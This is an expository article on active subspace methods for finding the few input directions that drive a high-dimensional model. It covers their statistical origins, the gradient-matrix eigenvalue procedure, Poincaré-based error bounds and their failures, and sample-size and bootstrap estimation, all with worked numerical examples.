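# Active subspaces and low-dimensional structure as a way to explain high-dimensional black-box models

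## What does it mean for a model to depend on only a few directions?

An active subspace is spanned by the few directions in a model's input space along which the output changes most, on average. Along all other directions, the output stays nearly flat. Engineers look for active subspaces in simulators with dozens or hundreds of inputs, but the same mathematics applies to any smooth black-box model, meaning a function that a computer can evaluate but whose workings nobody can read. If such a model responds to only one or two combinations of its inputs, plotting the output against those combinations shows how the whole model behaves.

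A model here is a function f that takes a list of m numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₘ), and returns one number. In *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model*, Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli (2018) studied a model with m = 5 that takes electrical properties of a solar cell and returns the cell's maximum power. They expect a scientist using a simulator to ask which inputs change the prediction most, how precisely one must know them, and which settings push the prediction outside a safe region.

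Evaluating a function on a grid may be feasible with five inputs, but not with a hundred. A grid with 10 values for each of 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ points, and a computer that had evaluated a billion points every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Richard Bellman named this the curse of dimensionality. Random sampling does not avoid the problem, because any feasible number of samples leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty. *Projection Pursuit Regression* (Friedman and Stuetzle, 1980) shows that even with only ten inputs, spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that holds 10% of the data must span about 80% of the range of every input, so it is hardly local. Learning about a high-dimensional function from a feasible number of evaluations therefore requires assuming that it has some structure, such as dependence on only a few directions.

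### Two inputs, one direction

Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice*, open with a function small enough to check by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1.

The most useful fact about this function is that it effectively has a single input, a linear combination of x₁ and x₂. Ranking the two variables by importance does not reveal this. From the centre of the square, a step of 0.1 in x₁ raises the output from 1 to 1.0725, and the same step in x₂ raises it to 1.0305. Over the whole square, the output variance due to x₁ alone is 0.1915, and that due to x₂ alone is 0.0361. Both calculations correctly rank x₁ first, but neither shows that the two variables act through one combination.

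That input is 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, a linear combination, which means each input is multiplied by a fixed weight and the results are added. The points (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.7) are quite different, but the combination equals 0.42 at both, so the output is 1.52 at both. The weights (0.7, 0.3) also define a direction in the square. The output changes fastest along this direction and doesn't change at right angles to it, along (0.3, −0.7).

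The gradient shows this without our having to guess a formula. At each point, it lists the function's rate of change with respect to each input. Here it is (0.7, 0.3) at the centre and about (1.90, 0.82) at the corner (1, 1). It grows longer as the output rises but points the same way everywhere. The slope in another direction is found by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of that direction and adding the results. For the direction (0.3, −0.7) at the centre, the slope is 0.21 − 0.21 = 0.

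Functions of this kind are ridge functions. Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017), in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery*, define them as functions of the form

f(x) = g(Aᵀx),

where the matrix A has m rows and n columns, with n smaller than m. Each column of A holds the weights of one linear combination, Aᵀx computes all n of them, and the function g (the profile) turns those n numbers into the output. In the example A is the single column (0.7, 0.3) and g is the exponential. The flatness follows in one line. Take any step w at right angles to every column of A, so that Aᵀw = 0. Then f(x + w) = g(Aᵀx + Aᵀw) = g(Aᵀx) = f(x), wherever x is and however long the step. Statisticians also call these functions index models, and the name has nothing to do with ridge regression, a technique for stabilising linear fits. A single unit of a neural network is a ridge function too, since it applies a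 fixed curve to one weighted sum of its inputs. A network that combines thousands of units with different weights need not be one.

The function determines the span of A's columns, but not the columns themselves. The span is the set of all points one can reach from the origin by adding up multiples of the columns. It is a subspace, so one direction spans a line and two span a plane. Suppose a model with 100 inputs returns the product x₁x₂. One analyst reports that it depends on x₁ and x₂. Another reports that it depends on x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Both are right, because the two pairs of directions span the same plane. Li (1991) makes the general point in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* that without further assumptions about g, data can identify the space but not the individual vectors.

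Exact ridge functions are probably uncommon in practice. Glaws and colleagues think real models more often vary a little in the remaining directions than not at all. Active subspace methods therefore relax the definition. *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces* (Wycoff, Binois and Wild, 2020) requires only that slopes along the neglected directions be much smaller, in expectation, than slopes along the others. Some models fail even this looser condition because they respond strongly to changes in every direction.

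An expectation requires an input distribution ρ, which specifies how often each input occurs. It might be uniform over a box of permitted settings, or a bell curve around a nominal design. The choice of ρ can change how many directions a model depends on. Glaws and colleagues construct a function that equals (aᵀx)² where all inputs are positive and (bᵀx)² everywhere else, with a and b pointing in different directions. If ρ draws only positive inputs, the function depends on one direction, a. If ρ is a bell curve centred on zero, it depends on two. A claim that a model has one important direction therefore depends on the input distribution, and a reader needs to know which one the analyst used to interpret it.

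The method takes its directions from the eigenvectors of a matrix that averages products of gradient entries. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so those two directions are eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 3 and 1.

### Few inputs, few combinations, few curved coordinates

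People who call a model "low-dimensional" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not always carry over to the others.

A model is sparse if only a few of its inputs matter. For example, a model with 100 inputs that returns exp(x₁) is sparse. An analyst who establishes this can fix the other 99 inputs at nominal values. The remaining input, x₁, keeps its original name and unit.

The subspace claim is that only a few linear combinations of a model's inputs matter. Every sparse model, meaning one that depends on only a few of its inputs, satisfies this claim because each coordinate axis is a direction. But a model can satisfy the claim without being sparse. For example, a model that returns the exponential of the average of its 100 inputs depends on only one direction, yet every input counts equally, so ranking the inputs gives no reason to drop any of them.

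The manifold claim is that only a few curved coordinates matter. The function x₁² + … + x₁₀₀², the squared distance from the origin, depends on one such coordinate, the distance itself. No small set of linear combinations of the inputs determines its output, because the function rises equally in all directions from the origin. Constantine, Dow and Wang treat the general form h(xᵀMx), where M is a symmetric matrix. Except for degenerate choices of h, such a function is flat only along directions that M sends to zero. For the squared distance, M is the identity matrix, which sends no direction to zero, so an active subspace analysis would find 100 active directions for a function of one variable. Friedman and Stuetzle warn that their method also has trouble with surfaces that vary equally strongly along all linear combinations.

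The word "manifold" can also be confusing because it often refers to the hypothesis that the inputs themselves lie near a curved surface, as photographs do within the space of all possible pixel arrays. The claim here is about the output. Wu and Maggioni (2024) distinguish the two in *Conditional regression for the Nonlinear Single-Variable Model*. In their model, the output depends only on how far along an unknown curve the point nearest the input lies, while the inputs may vary in every dimension within a tube around that curve. They also remark that curved inner maps are less well understood than linear ones, which is a good reason to try the linear version first but not a reason to expect it to hold.

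Each step from sparsity to directions to curved manifolds covers more models but makes the structure harder for a person to interpret. A sparse model depends on a few inputs, which already have names. A direction is a list of weights on the inputs, and the weighted combination may or may not correspond to something recognisable. A curved coordinate may have no description shorter than the procedure that computes it.

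Principal component analysis, the most familiar way of reducing dimensions, finds the directions in which the inputs vary most. It doesn't use the output, so it can't show which directions the output depends on. Suppose a model's inputs are a temperature that ranges over hundreds of degrees and a valve setting that ranges from 0 to 1, and only the valve affects the output. Principal component analysis of the raw inputs will pick out the temperature. Rescaling both inputs to equal spread doesn't solve the problem, because if they vary independently, the variance is then the same in every direction and the method can't single one out. The square in the worked example is such a case, since its inputs spread equally in every direction while the output varies along only one. The two methods are easy to confuse because both take eigenvectors of an averaged matrix, but principal component analysis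 averages products of the inputs' deviations from their means, while the active subspace method averages products of slopes.

### Where the idea came from

Statisticians reached the idea first, while looking for ways to fit curves to data with many variables. Friedman and Stuetzle's method models the response as a sum of smooth one-dimensional functions, each applied to its own linear combination of the inputs. It searches for the combination whose smooth curve explains the most remaining variance, subtracts that curve, and repeats until the gain falls below a threshold. Friedman and Stuetzle tried it on 213 air-pollution records from San Jose with five weather variables. The first direction it found was temperature minus wind speed, in standardised units. Pollution stayed roughly constant for low values of that difference and rose in a straight line for high ones. The second direction was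 essentially the wind direction at 4 a.m. and had a much smaller effect.

That is about as easy to interpret as a learned direction gets. In their particle-physics example, by contrast, the fit explained over 99% of the variance but used nine directions to describe a function of six variables. Each term was a simple curve that one could plot, but the fit did not reduce the dimension.

Li's sliced inverse regression, from 1991, estimates the average inputs for a given output value, instead of predicting the output from the inputs. The method rescales the inputs to equal spread and zero correlation, sorts the data by output, cuts it into slices, averages the inputs within each slice, and runs a principal component analysis on those averages. Principal component analysis normally ignores the output, but it is useful here because the slices are based on the output. In simulations with 400 observations,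 Li reduced ten inputs to two. The theory requires a condition on the input distribution, which bell curves satisfy.

R. Dennis Cook developed the surrounding theory, sufficient dimension reduction. It centers on the smallest subspace for which knowing an input's position within it leaves nothing more to learn about the output from the rest of the input. In 1994, Cook applied several of the theory's tools to a contaminant-transport model from Los Alamos, the first use of them on a simulator that Glaws and colleagues know of.

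Li had already pointed out that every gradient of the function lies in the subspace one is looking for, so a principal component analysis of the gradients would find it. But he noted that derivatives are hard to estimate from scattered high-dimensional data. In 1993 Alexander Samarov nonetheless studied estimates of quantities he called average derivative functionals, one of which is exactly the matrix that active subspace methods use today.

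Engineers can often obtain gradients much more easily, because some simulators can compute their own through algorithmic differentiation or related techniques. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Trent Russi used such gradients to build approximations of chemical-kinetics models that take little computation, and he coined the phrase "active subspace". Constantine, Dow and Wang then developed the theory, including error bounds, and tested the method on a differential equation with 100 random parameters.

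A statistician typically has observed records with noisy outputs and an input distribution that the statistician didn't choose and doesn't know exactly. An engineer chooses the inputs and their distribution ρ, and gets the same output every time from the same settings. Glaws and colleagues prove that, for a noiseless function, Cook's condition holds exactly when the function is a ridge function, so the two traditions' central definitions agree in that case. The interpretation of error does not automatically carry over, because an engineer's estimate of a subspace is uncertain only because of which points the engineer happened to run.

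### What the directions are for

People may want an explanation of a model to predict its outputs, identify what drives them, or find its faults. Knowing the few directions a model depends on helps more with some of these aims than others.

Prediction requires only the right subspace and a good estimate of g, whether or not anyone can interpret the directions. The nine-term particle-physics fit is excellent by this standard. Explaining what drives the output also requires directions that people can interpret. Temperature minus wind speed qualifies because a meteorologist can say why hot, still air holds dust. A weighted sum of 100 inputs may predict just as well but mean nothing to anyone. When there are two or more directions, the analyst can also replace them with other combinations that span the same space, so any names for them are partly a choice.

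Fault-finding is the hardest case, because a function that is flat on average along a direction can still be steep where ρ places little or no probability. In the two-part function above, an analyst who sampled only positive inputs would never discover b. A fault may well lie in a small region of the domain, and Constantine, Dow and Wang warn that if a high-dimensional function varies only within such a region, the sampled gradients may not reveal the directions that matter there.

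## How does the active subspace method find those directions?

The active subspace method collects a model's gradients at many input points and finds the directions they mostly point along. Running the model usually takes the most computing time. The rest is linear algebra on a matrix with one row and one column per input variable, and Constantine and colleagues expect a personal computer to handle it for hundreds or thousands of variables.

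### The procedure

Suppose f has m inputs and the analyst has settled on an input distribution ρ. The analysis then runs as follows.

1. Draw M inputs at random from ρ.
2. Run the model at each of them, and record the output f and the gradient ∇f.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives an m × m matrix, and average the M matrices. The result estimates C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ], where E means the average over ρ.
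4. Compute the eigenvalues of C, in descending order λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₘ, and the matching eigenvectors w₁, …, wₘ, each scaled to length 1. Place the eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W.
5. Look for a gap, meaning a large drop from one eigenvalue to the next. If the drop comes after λₙ, keep n directions. Split W into W₁, its first n columns, and W₂, the rest.
6. Compute the active variables y = W₁ᵀx for every sampled input.
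7. Plot the recorded outputs against y. This is the summary plot, and it needs no new runs.
8. Fit a function g of n variables to the plotted points, and use g(W₁ᵀx) as a surrogate model for f(x).

The entry of C in row i and column k is the average product of the slopes with respect to xᵢ and xₖ. Each diagonal entry is therefore the average squared slope for one input. The off-diagonal entries describe how the slopes for different inputs are related. Without them, the method could only rank individual inputs, not find combinations of them.

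Averaging the gradients themselves would let slopes of opposite sign cancel. For f(x) = x² with x uniform between −1 and 1, the slope 2x averages zero even though the function is not flat, while the squared slope averages 4/3. Unlike a covariance matrix, C does not subtract the mean gradient. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so subtracting the mean would leave zero and lose the only direction along which the function changes.

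Because C is symmetric, its eigenvectors are at right angles, and W rotates the input space (perhaps with a reflection). This loses no information, since every input x still equals W₁y + W₂z, where z = W₂ᵀx holds the inactive variables. The number of variables falls only when the analyst drops z.

The number of directions to keep is partly a judgment. Teixeira Parente (2019), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Approximating Functions in Active Subspaces*, counts the eigenvalues before the gap and calls the size of the gap crucial to the quality of the approximation. Constantine and colleagues choose n small enough that they can cover the active variables with a reasonable number of design points, and they treat whatever the discarded directions contribute as noise. Visualizing the model sets a stricter limit, because a summary plot can show only one or two active variables. Sampling error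 also makes the eigenvalues uncertain, and some models supply no gradients, which the next section covers.

The same method works for models with more complicated inputs and outputs. If a model has several outputs, the Jacobian, which has one row of slopes per output, replaces the gradient. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (Zahm, Constantine and colleagues, 2018) analyses a matrix that, in the simplest case, is a weighted sum of the C matrices of the separate outputs. The weights express how much an error in each output matters. *Active Subspaces in Infinite Dimension* (Kundu and Wycoff, 2025) extends the method to models whose input is a whole function, such as the inflow profile of a jet. The eigenvectors are then functions too, and one can often plot them, which may make them easier to interpret than a long list of weights.

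### Why each eigenvalue is a mean squared slope

The eigenvalues would be arbitrary numbers if they did not measure something about f. They do, and the proof takes a few lines. Let w be any direction of length 1. The slope of f along w at the point x is wᵀ∇f(x), so the squared slope is

(wᵀ∇f)² = (wᵀ∇f)(∇fᵀw) = wᵀ(∇f ∇fᵀ)w.

Now average over ρ. Since w is the same at every point, it can stay outside the average:

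E[(wᵀ∇f)²] = wᵀ E[∇f ∇fᵀ] w = wᵀCw.

If w is the eigenvector wᵢ, then Cwᵢ = λᵢwᵢ, and the right-hand side becomes λᵢwᵢᵀwᵢ. The eigenvector has length 1, so wᵢᵀwᵢ = 1 and the mean squared slope along wᵢ is λᵢ.

So no eigenvalue is negative. The mean squared slope along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so no direction is steeper on average than w₁ or flatter than wₘ. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the mean squared length of the gradient. The error bound below depends on the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, which is the mean squared length of the gradient's component in the inactive directions.

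If λᵢ = 0, the squared slope along wᵢ averages zero. Because a squared slope is never negative, it must be zero almost everywhere, and if f has a continuous gradient, it is zero everywhere ρ is positive. Moving along wᵢ therefore never changes the output. If all the discarded eigenvalues are zero, f is exactly a ridge function, f(x) = g(W₁ᵀx), and the reduction introduces no error. Constantine and colleagues prove this for ordinary inputs, and Kundu and Wycoff for inputs that are themselves functions.

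The argument works only if the path between two inputs stays inside the region that ρ covers. For example, the inputs could fall into two separate boxes, with the model returning 0 throughout one and 1 throughout the other. The gradient would then be zero at every permitted input, so every eigenvalue would be zero, but the output would not be constant.

A small eigenvalue is much weaker evidence that a direction is unimportant than a zero eigenvalue is. If f has a slope of 10 along some direction for one input in ten thousand, and no slope along it elsewhere, the eigenvalue is 10²/10,000 = 0.01. An analyst comparing this with a leading eigenvalue of 3 would drop the direction and miss any fault the steep slope causes.

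### The exponential example

The function f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) from the previous section is simple enough that we can compute C exactly. Write a for the column (0.7, 0.3). The gradient is f·a at every point, so

C = E[f² aaᵀ] = E[f²]·aaᵀ.

With both inputs uniform between −1 and 1, E[f²] = (sinh(1.4)/1.4) × (sinh(0.6)/0.6) ≈ 1.360 × 1.061 ≈ 1.443, so the rows of C are about (0.707, 0.303) and (0.303, 0.130).

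Multiplying C by a gives 1.443 × 0.58 × a ≈ 0.837a, because aᵀa = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. So a is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ₁ ≈ 0.837. Multiplying C by the flat direction (0.3, −0.7) gives zero, because that direction is at right angles to a, so λ₂ = 0.

Scaling a to length 1 gives w₁ ≈ (0.919, 0.394), so the active variable is y = 0.919x₁ + 0.394x₂. The profile is g(y) = exp(0.762y), and every run lies exactly on this curve in the summary plot. The inputs (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.7), which have the same output, both have y ≈ 0.551 and appear at the same point. The diagonal entries of C, 0.707 and 0.130, would only have let us rank the two inputs.

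Every gradient of this function points along a, so one gradient would have been enough to find the direction. Constantine and colleagues note that this holds for any function of a single linear combination, as long as the gradient isn't zero at the chosen point.

### The best function of the active variables

When the discarded eigenvalues are not zero, inputs with the same y can have different outputs, but g(y) must be a single number. To minimize the mean squared error, we define g(y) as the average of f over all inputs x with W₁ᵀx = y, weighted by ρ. For any prediction c, the mean squared error over these inputs is the variance of f among them plus the squared difference between c and this average. Only the second term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals the average.

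Setting the inactive variables to zero gives a simple approximation of the model, f(W₁y). *Active Subspaces* (2024), an online introduction to the method, explains that many inputs share the same y, and this approximation uses only one of them and ignores the rest. The size of the resulting error depends on the model, and the quadratic below gives an example.

Analysts can't in practice average over all the inputs that share a value of y, so they estimate g from a few runs. Constantine and colleagues choose design points across the range of y, find inputs that map to them, run the model there and fit a smooth surface. With N independent runs at each design point, the error bound in the next subsection grows by a factor of 1 + 1/N, before any error from fitting the surface. A single run per point therefore at most doubles the bound. Because the inactive variables also affect each run's output,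 Constantine and colleagues recommend a smoothing fit rather than one that passes through every point. Teixeira Parente adds that the resulting function is random, because another draw of the inactive variables would produce a slightly different one.

When the inputs must stay in a box, W₁y can fall outside it even though a permitted input has the same y. In the exponential example, y = 1.3 gives a W₁y of about (1.195, 0.512), which lies outside the square, but the input (1, 0.967) has the same y and is permitted. With many inputs, Constantine and colleagues find such points by linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints.

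### Bounding the error

The discarded eigenvalues limit how much accuracy the analyst loses by dropping the inactive variables. If g is the average just defined, then

E[(f − g)²] ≤ C_P (λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ),

where C_P is a number called the Poincaré constant.

It comes from a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary, given how steep it is. For a suitable distribution there is a constant C_P such that every smooth function h satisfies

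Var(h) ≤ C_P E[‖∇h‖²].

Var(h) is the variance of h, and ‖∇h‖² is the squared length of its gradient. The idea is that a function can differ from its average only if it slopes somewhere, and the same slopes can add up to a larger difference over a wider domain. For one input uniform between −1 and 1, the smallest constant that works for every h is 4/π² ≈ 0.405. The function sin(πx/2) reaches it, with a variance of 1/2 and a mean squared slope of π²/8. Doubling the interval's width multiplies the constant by four. No finite constant works for the two separate boxes described earlier, because a function can be flat in each box and still take a different value in each.

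The error bound follows from applying this inequality to the inactive variables z alone. When y is fixed, the output varies with z around its average g(y), and its variance is the mean squared error of g at that y. By the Poincaré inequality, this variance is at most C_P times the mean squared slope of f with respect to z. After averaging over y, E[(f − g)²] is at most C_P times the mean squared slope over all the inactive directions. This mean squared slope equals λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ, as shown in the eigenvalue proof.

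The summary plot shows the left-hand side directly. At a given y, the vertical spread of the points is the variation that the inactive variables cause. The variance at each y, averaged over y, is the error of the best possible g. The reduction therefore works if the points form a thin curve, whatever the value of C_P, but no choice of g will be accurate if they form a cloud.

### Checking the bound on a quadratic

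A function with three inputs shows how close the bound comes. Take

f(x) = ½(3x₁² + 0.3x₂² + 0.1x₃²),

with each input uniform between −1 and 1. The gradient is (3x₁, 0.3x₂, 0.1x₃). The inputs are independent with mean zero, so the products of different entries average zero and C is diagonal. Since x² averages 1/3 on this interval, the eigenvalues are 9/3 = 3, 0.09/3 = 0.03 and 0.01/3 ≈ 0.0033. They drop by a factor of 100 after the first, which suggests keeping one direction, the x₁ axis.

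The best g then keeps the term in x₁ and replaces the others by their averages, which gives g(x₁) = 1.5x₁² + 0.067. Its true mean squared error is the variance of the two dropped terms. A term ½cx² has variance c²/45, so the error is (0.09 + 0.01)/45 ≈ 0.0022. The total variance is 0.202, so g reproduces about 98.9% of it using one direction out of three.

The inactive variables are x₂ and x₃. When inputs are independent, their joint Poincaré constant is the largest of their separate constants, which here is 4/π² ≈ 0.405. Multiplying this by the sum of the discarded eigenvalues gives a bound of 0.405 × 0.0333 ≈ 0.0135.

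| Directions kept | Sum of discarded eigenvalues | Bound | True error | Share of variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.033 | 1.229 | 0.2022 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.0333 | 0.0135 | 0.0022 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.0033 | 0.00135 | 0.00022 | 0.11% |

The bound holds in every row but is about six times too large each time. Its constant has to cover the worst possible function, the half-wave sin(πx/2), for which variance divided by mean squared slope is 0.405. For a parabola centred on the interval, that ratio is only 1/15, or 0.067. An analyst who needed a precise error could therefore guarantee only, from the bound alone, that dropping two inputs loses less than 6.7% of the variance.

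The shortcut of setting the inactive variables to zero is less accurate here. It gives 1.5x₁², and leaving out the 0.067 adds 0.0044 to the squared error, tripling it to 0.0067.

The bound's tightness depends on the input distribution as well as the function. Suppose the three inputs instead follow independent standard normal distributions, bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, for which C_P = 1. The eigenvalues become 9, 0.09 and 0.01. Keeping one direction gives a bound of 0.10 and a true error of 0.05. Zahm and colleagues prove that the bound is twice the true error for every quadratic form under standard normal inputs when the analyst keeps the leading eigenvectors. They find that the bound equals the error for linear functions.

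An analyst can measure the error by comparing g with the model on fresh runs. The bound is more useful as a reason to look for a gap in the eigenvalues, because it lets us expect a small error when the discarded eigenvalues are small.

### Where the guarantee weakens

Constantine and colleagues wrote that the constant in their bound depends only on the input domain and ρ. Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2020) show in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* that this is not true in general, and credit Olivier Zahm with pointing out the mistake. The derivation above applies the Poincaré inequality after fixing y, so the inequality must hold for the distribution of the inactive variables given y, and holding for ρ as a whole is not enough. That conditional distribution depends on which directions are inactive, and therefore on f. *Learning What Matters* (2026), which applies the bound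 to robot exploration, explicitly assumes a Poincaré inequality for the conditional distributions.

Common choices of ρ cause no trouble. For standard normal inputs, the inactive variables are also standard normal whatever y is, so the constant is 1. *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026) relies on this for inputs that represent a field on a grid, because the bound then does not explicitly depend on how many numbers describe the field. For normal inputs with unequal spreads or correlations, the largest variance in any direction can be used as the constant.

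Uniform inputs on a bounded convex region are also safe, though the constant can grow with the number of inputs. A general result for such regions gives a constant of (d/π)², where d is the region's diameter. (Teixeira Parente and colleagues print d/π, but the constant is a squared error divided by a squared slope, so it must have units of squared length.) A cube with sides from −1 to 1 has diameter 2√m, which makes the constant 4m/π². In the quadratic example, this would give a bound of 0.041, about 18 times the true error. The smaller constant of 4/π² applied there only because the inactive directions were aligned with independent inputs.

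The bound can fail when inputs have heavier tails. Teixeira Parente and colleagues consider two independent inputs with exponential distributions, which engineers often use for waiting times, and an active direction at 45° between the axes. A model that depends mainly on the total of two waiting times would have this direction. The active variable is y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and since neither input can be negative, the inactive variable must lie between −y and y. It is uniform on that interval, whose Poincaré constant is 4y²/π². Because y has no upper limit, no single constant works for every y, even though the exponential distribution itself satisfies a Poincaré inequality. At other angles the constant is finite, but it grows without limit as the angle approaches 45°. An analyst who chooses ρ before seeing the gradients can't know whether the problem will arise.

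Teixeira Parente and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee by assuming that the squared length of the gradient never exceeds some number L. For a number ε > 0 that the analyst chooses,

E[(f − g)²] ≤ C_ε (λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ)^(1/(1+ε)),

provided the constant C_ε is finite. This constant depends on an average over y of a power of the conditional Poincaré constants, so it can be finite even when they have no upper limit. The price is the exponent. With ε = 1, for example, the bound shrinks only as fast as the square root of the discarded eigenvalues. A smaller ε brings the exponent closer to 1, but C_ε then grows.

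The two waiting times at 45° show how much is lost when L = 1 and the discarded eigenvalue is one millionth. For standard normal inputs, the ordinary bound would be one millionth. Here, the bound is about 6 with ε = 2, which is worthless because a function with slopes of at most 1 cannot have a variance above 2 under these inputs. The bound falls to 0.12 with ε = 0.5 and 0.028 with ε = 0.1. Much of the difference comes from a factor of 432 in the formula, which has to hold for a very broad class of distributions. Replacing the general constant with the exact conditional constant, 4y²/π², makes each of the three bounds about 355 times smaller. With more exponential inputs, the exact constant is harder to obtain and the general one increases quickly.

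There is also a difficulty that has nothing to do with tails. The method picks the subspace with the smallest bound, which need not be the subspace with the smallest error. Zahm and colleagues demonstrate this with sums of sine waves under standard normal inputs. A two-input case of their construction is

f(x₁, x₂) = sin(x₁) + ½ sin(4x₂).

The wave in x₁ is larger and contributes 0.43 to the variance, against 0.125 from x₂. But the wave in x₂ oscillates four times as fast, so its mean squared slope is 2.0, against 0.57 for x₁. The leading eigenvector therefore points almost exactly along x₂, and an analyst who keeps only that direction loses 78% of the variance, when keeping x₁ would have lost 22%. The bound still holds, since 0.57 is larger than 0.43, but minimizing it selects the input that explains less of the variance.

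For the same reason, a missing gap doesn't prove that a model needs many directions. With standard normal inputs, the function x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂) has eigenvalues of about 1 and 0.5, which suggests two active directions. The ripple in x₂ is steep, which makes the second eigenvalue large, but it is so small that x₁ alone accounts for all but 0.005% of the variance. Zahm and colleagues note that fast-falling eigenvalues are sufficient for a good low-dimensional approximation but not necessary, and they find that the method works best for functions that vary slowly. A summary plot would show the problem in both cases. The outputs of the two sine waves form a thick band when plotted against x₂, and the rippled function is almost a straight line when plotted against x₁.

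## How are the directions estimated from a limited number of model runs?

The gradient matrix C averages over every possible input, but an analyst can run the model at only some of them. If the model supplies exact gradients, a few dozen can be enough to reveal a large eigenvalue gap. Without them, the analyst must either estimate gradients with extra runs or get the directions from a surrogate model, whose directions may differ from the original model's.

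### How many gradients to sample

Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing Active Subspaces with Monte Carlo*, analyse the estimate Ĉ, which averages the gradient products from N randomly drawn inputs. They assume that the gradient's length never exceeds some number L. To estimate the k-th eigenvalue within a relative error ε, with high probability, it is then enough for N to be a constant times

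(L²/λ₁) × (λ₁/λₖ)² × log(m)/ε².

The number of inputs m appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 100 inputs to 10,000 doubles that factor. But by this formula, estimating an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than λ₁ takes 10,000 times as many samples as estimating λ₁.

The number of samples can grow faster than log m, because L²/λ₁ can also grow with m. L², the largest squared gradient length, is at least the mean squared length, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. If all m eigenvalues are equal, this sum is mλ₁, so L²/λ₁ is at least m. The number of samples grows slowly with m only for models whose gradients concentrate in a few directions.

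The bound is also very conservative. The quadratic ½(3x₁² + 0.3x₂² + 0.1x₃²) from the previous section has L² = 9.1, λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0.03. For a 95% chance of estimating an eigenvalue within 10%, the inequalities behind the formula require about 5,300 gradients for λ₁ and about 45 million for λ₂. A direct calculation from the spread of the squared slopes gives about 310 for either one.

An analyst doesn't know L or the eigenvalues beforehand anyway, so Constantine and Gleich recommend a rule of thumb:

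N = αk log(m),

where k is the number of eigenvalues to examine, α is between 2 and 10, and the logarithm is natural. They set k one or two higher than the number of directions the analyst could use, so that a gap after the last usable direction is visible. With k = 6 and α = 2, the rule gives 28 gradients for 10 inputs, 56 for 100 and 83 for 1,000. It leaves out the accuracy ε altogether. With 28 gradients, the estimate of λ₁ for the quadratic above would typically be off by about 17%, which is good enough to see a hundredfold gap but not to rank two similar eigenvalues.

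### Why the gap determines the accuracy

Errors in Ĉ affect the directions as well as the eigenvalues. Constantine and Gleich measure the distance between the true and estimated subspaces by the sine of the largest angle between them, which is 0 if they coincide and at most 1. If the error in Ĉ is at most ελ₁, and at most a fifth of the gap, then

distance ≤ 4ελ₁ / (λₙ − λₙ₊₁).

Halving the gap doubles this bound. For example, suppose C is a 2×2 matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 2 along the coordinate axes, and sampling error adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The leading eigenvector then turns by 0.6°. If the eigenvalues are 3 and 2.98, the same error turns it by 22.5°. If they are equal, every direction in the plane is equally steep, so there is no leading direction to estimate.

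Three directions can therefore be easier to estimate than one. Constantine and Gleich tested a quadratic function of ten inputs whose largest eigenvalue gap was between the third and fourth eigenvalues. Using 28 gradients, they estimated the three-dimensional subspace more accurately than the one- or two-dimensional ones. They advise keeping the directions that come before the largest gap, whereas users of principal component analysis often keep enough directions to reach a fixed share of the total variance.

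### What the bootstrap adds

The bootstrap estimates how much the results depend on the particular sample, without running the model again. It works as follows.

1. Draw N gradients from the N already computed, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute a new matrix from them, along with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
3. Record the eigenvalues and the distance between the new subspace and the original estimate.
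4. Repeat between 100 and 10,000 times.

The lowest and highest values of each eigenvalue form an interval. A gap between the intervals for two consecutive eigenvalues is better evidence of a true gap than one between two single estimates, and subspace distances near 1 indicate that the directions are unstable. Constantine and Gleich applied this method to a differential equation with 100 inputs. The intervals supported a gap after the first eigenvalue when the equation's random coefficient varied smoothly over space, and they narrowed when α rose from 2 to 10.

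The bootstrap can't detect anything the original sample missed. In the earlier example, a direction has a slope of 10 for one input in ten thousand and no slope elsewhere. A sample of 28 gradients has a 0.3% chance of including such an input. If it includes none, every bootstrap sample also has zero slope along that direction. Both ends of the interval for the mean squared slope are then zero, which an analyst could easily mistake for certainty.

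### Inputs that are whole functions

Sampling works even if the input is a function, for which C has infinitely many rows. Kundu and Wycoff sample B gradients, each also a function, and build a B × B matrix in which each entry is the inner product of two sampled gradients (typically the integral of their product), divided by B. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the estimate of C, and its eigenvectors give the weights for combining the sampled gradients into the estimate's eigenfunctions. The same method helps when the input is a long list of numbers, since 200 gradients of a model with a million inputs require only a 200 × 200 matrix.

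If the fourth power of the gradient's length has a finite average, the expected error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√B, where B is the number of samples. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore halves the bound on the error. The rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so having many inputs need not be an obstacle when gradients are available.

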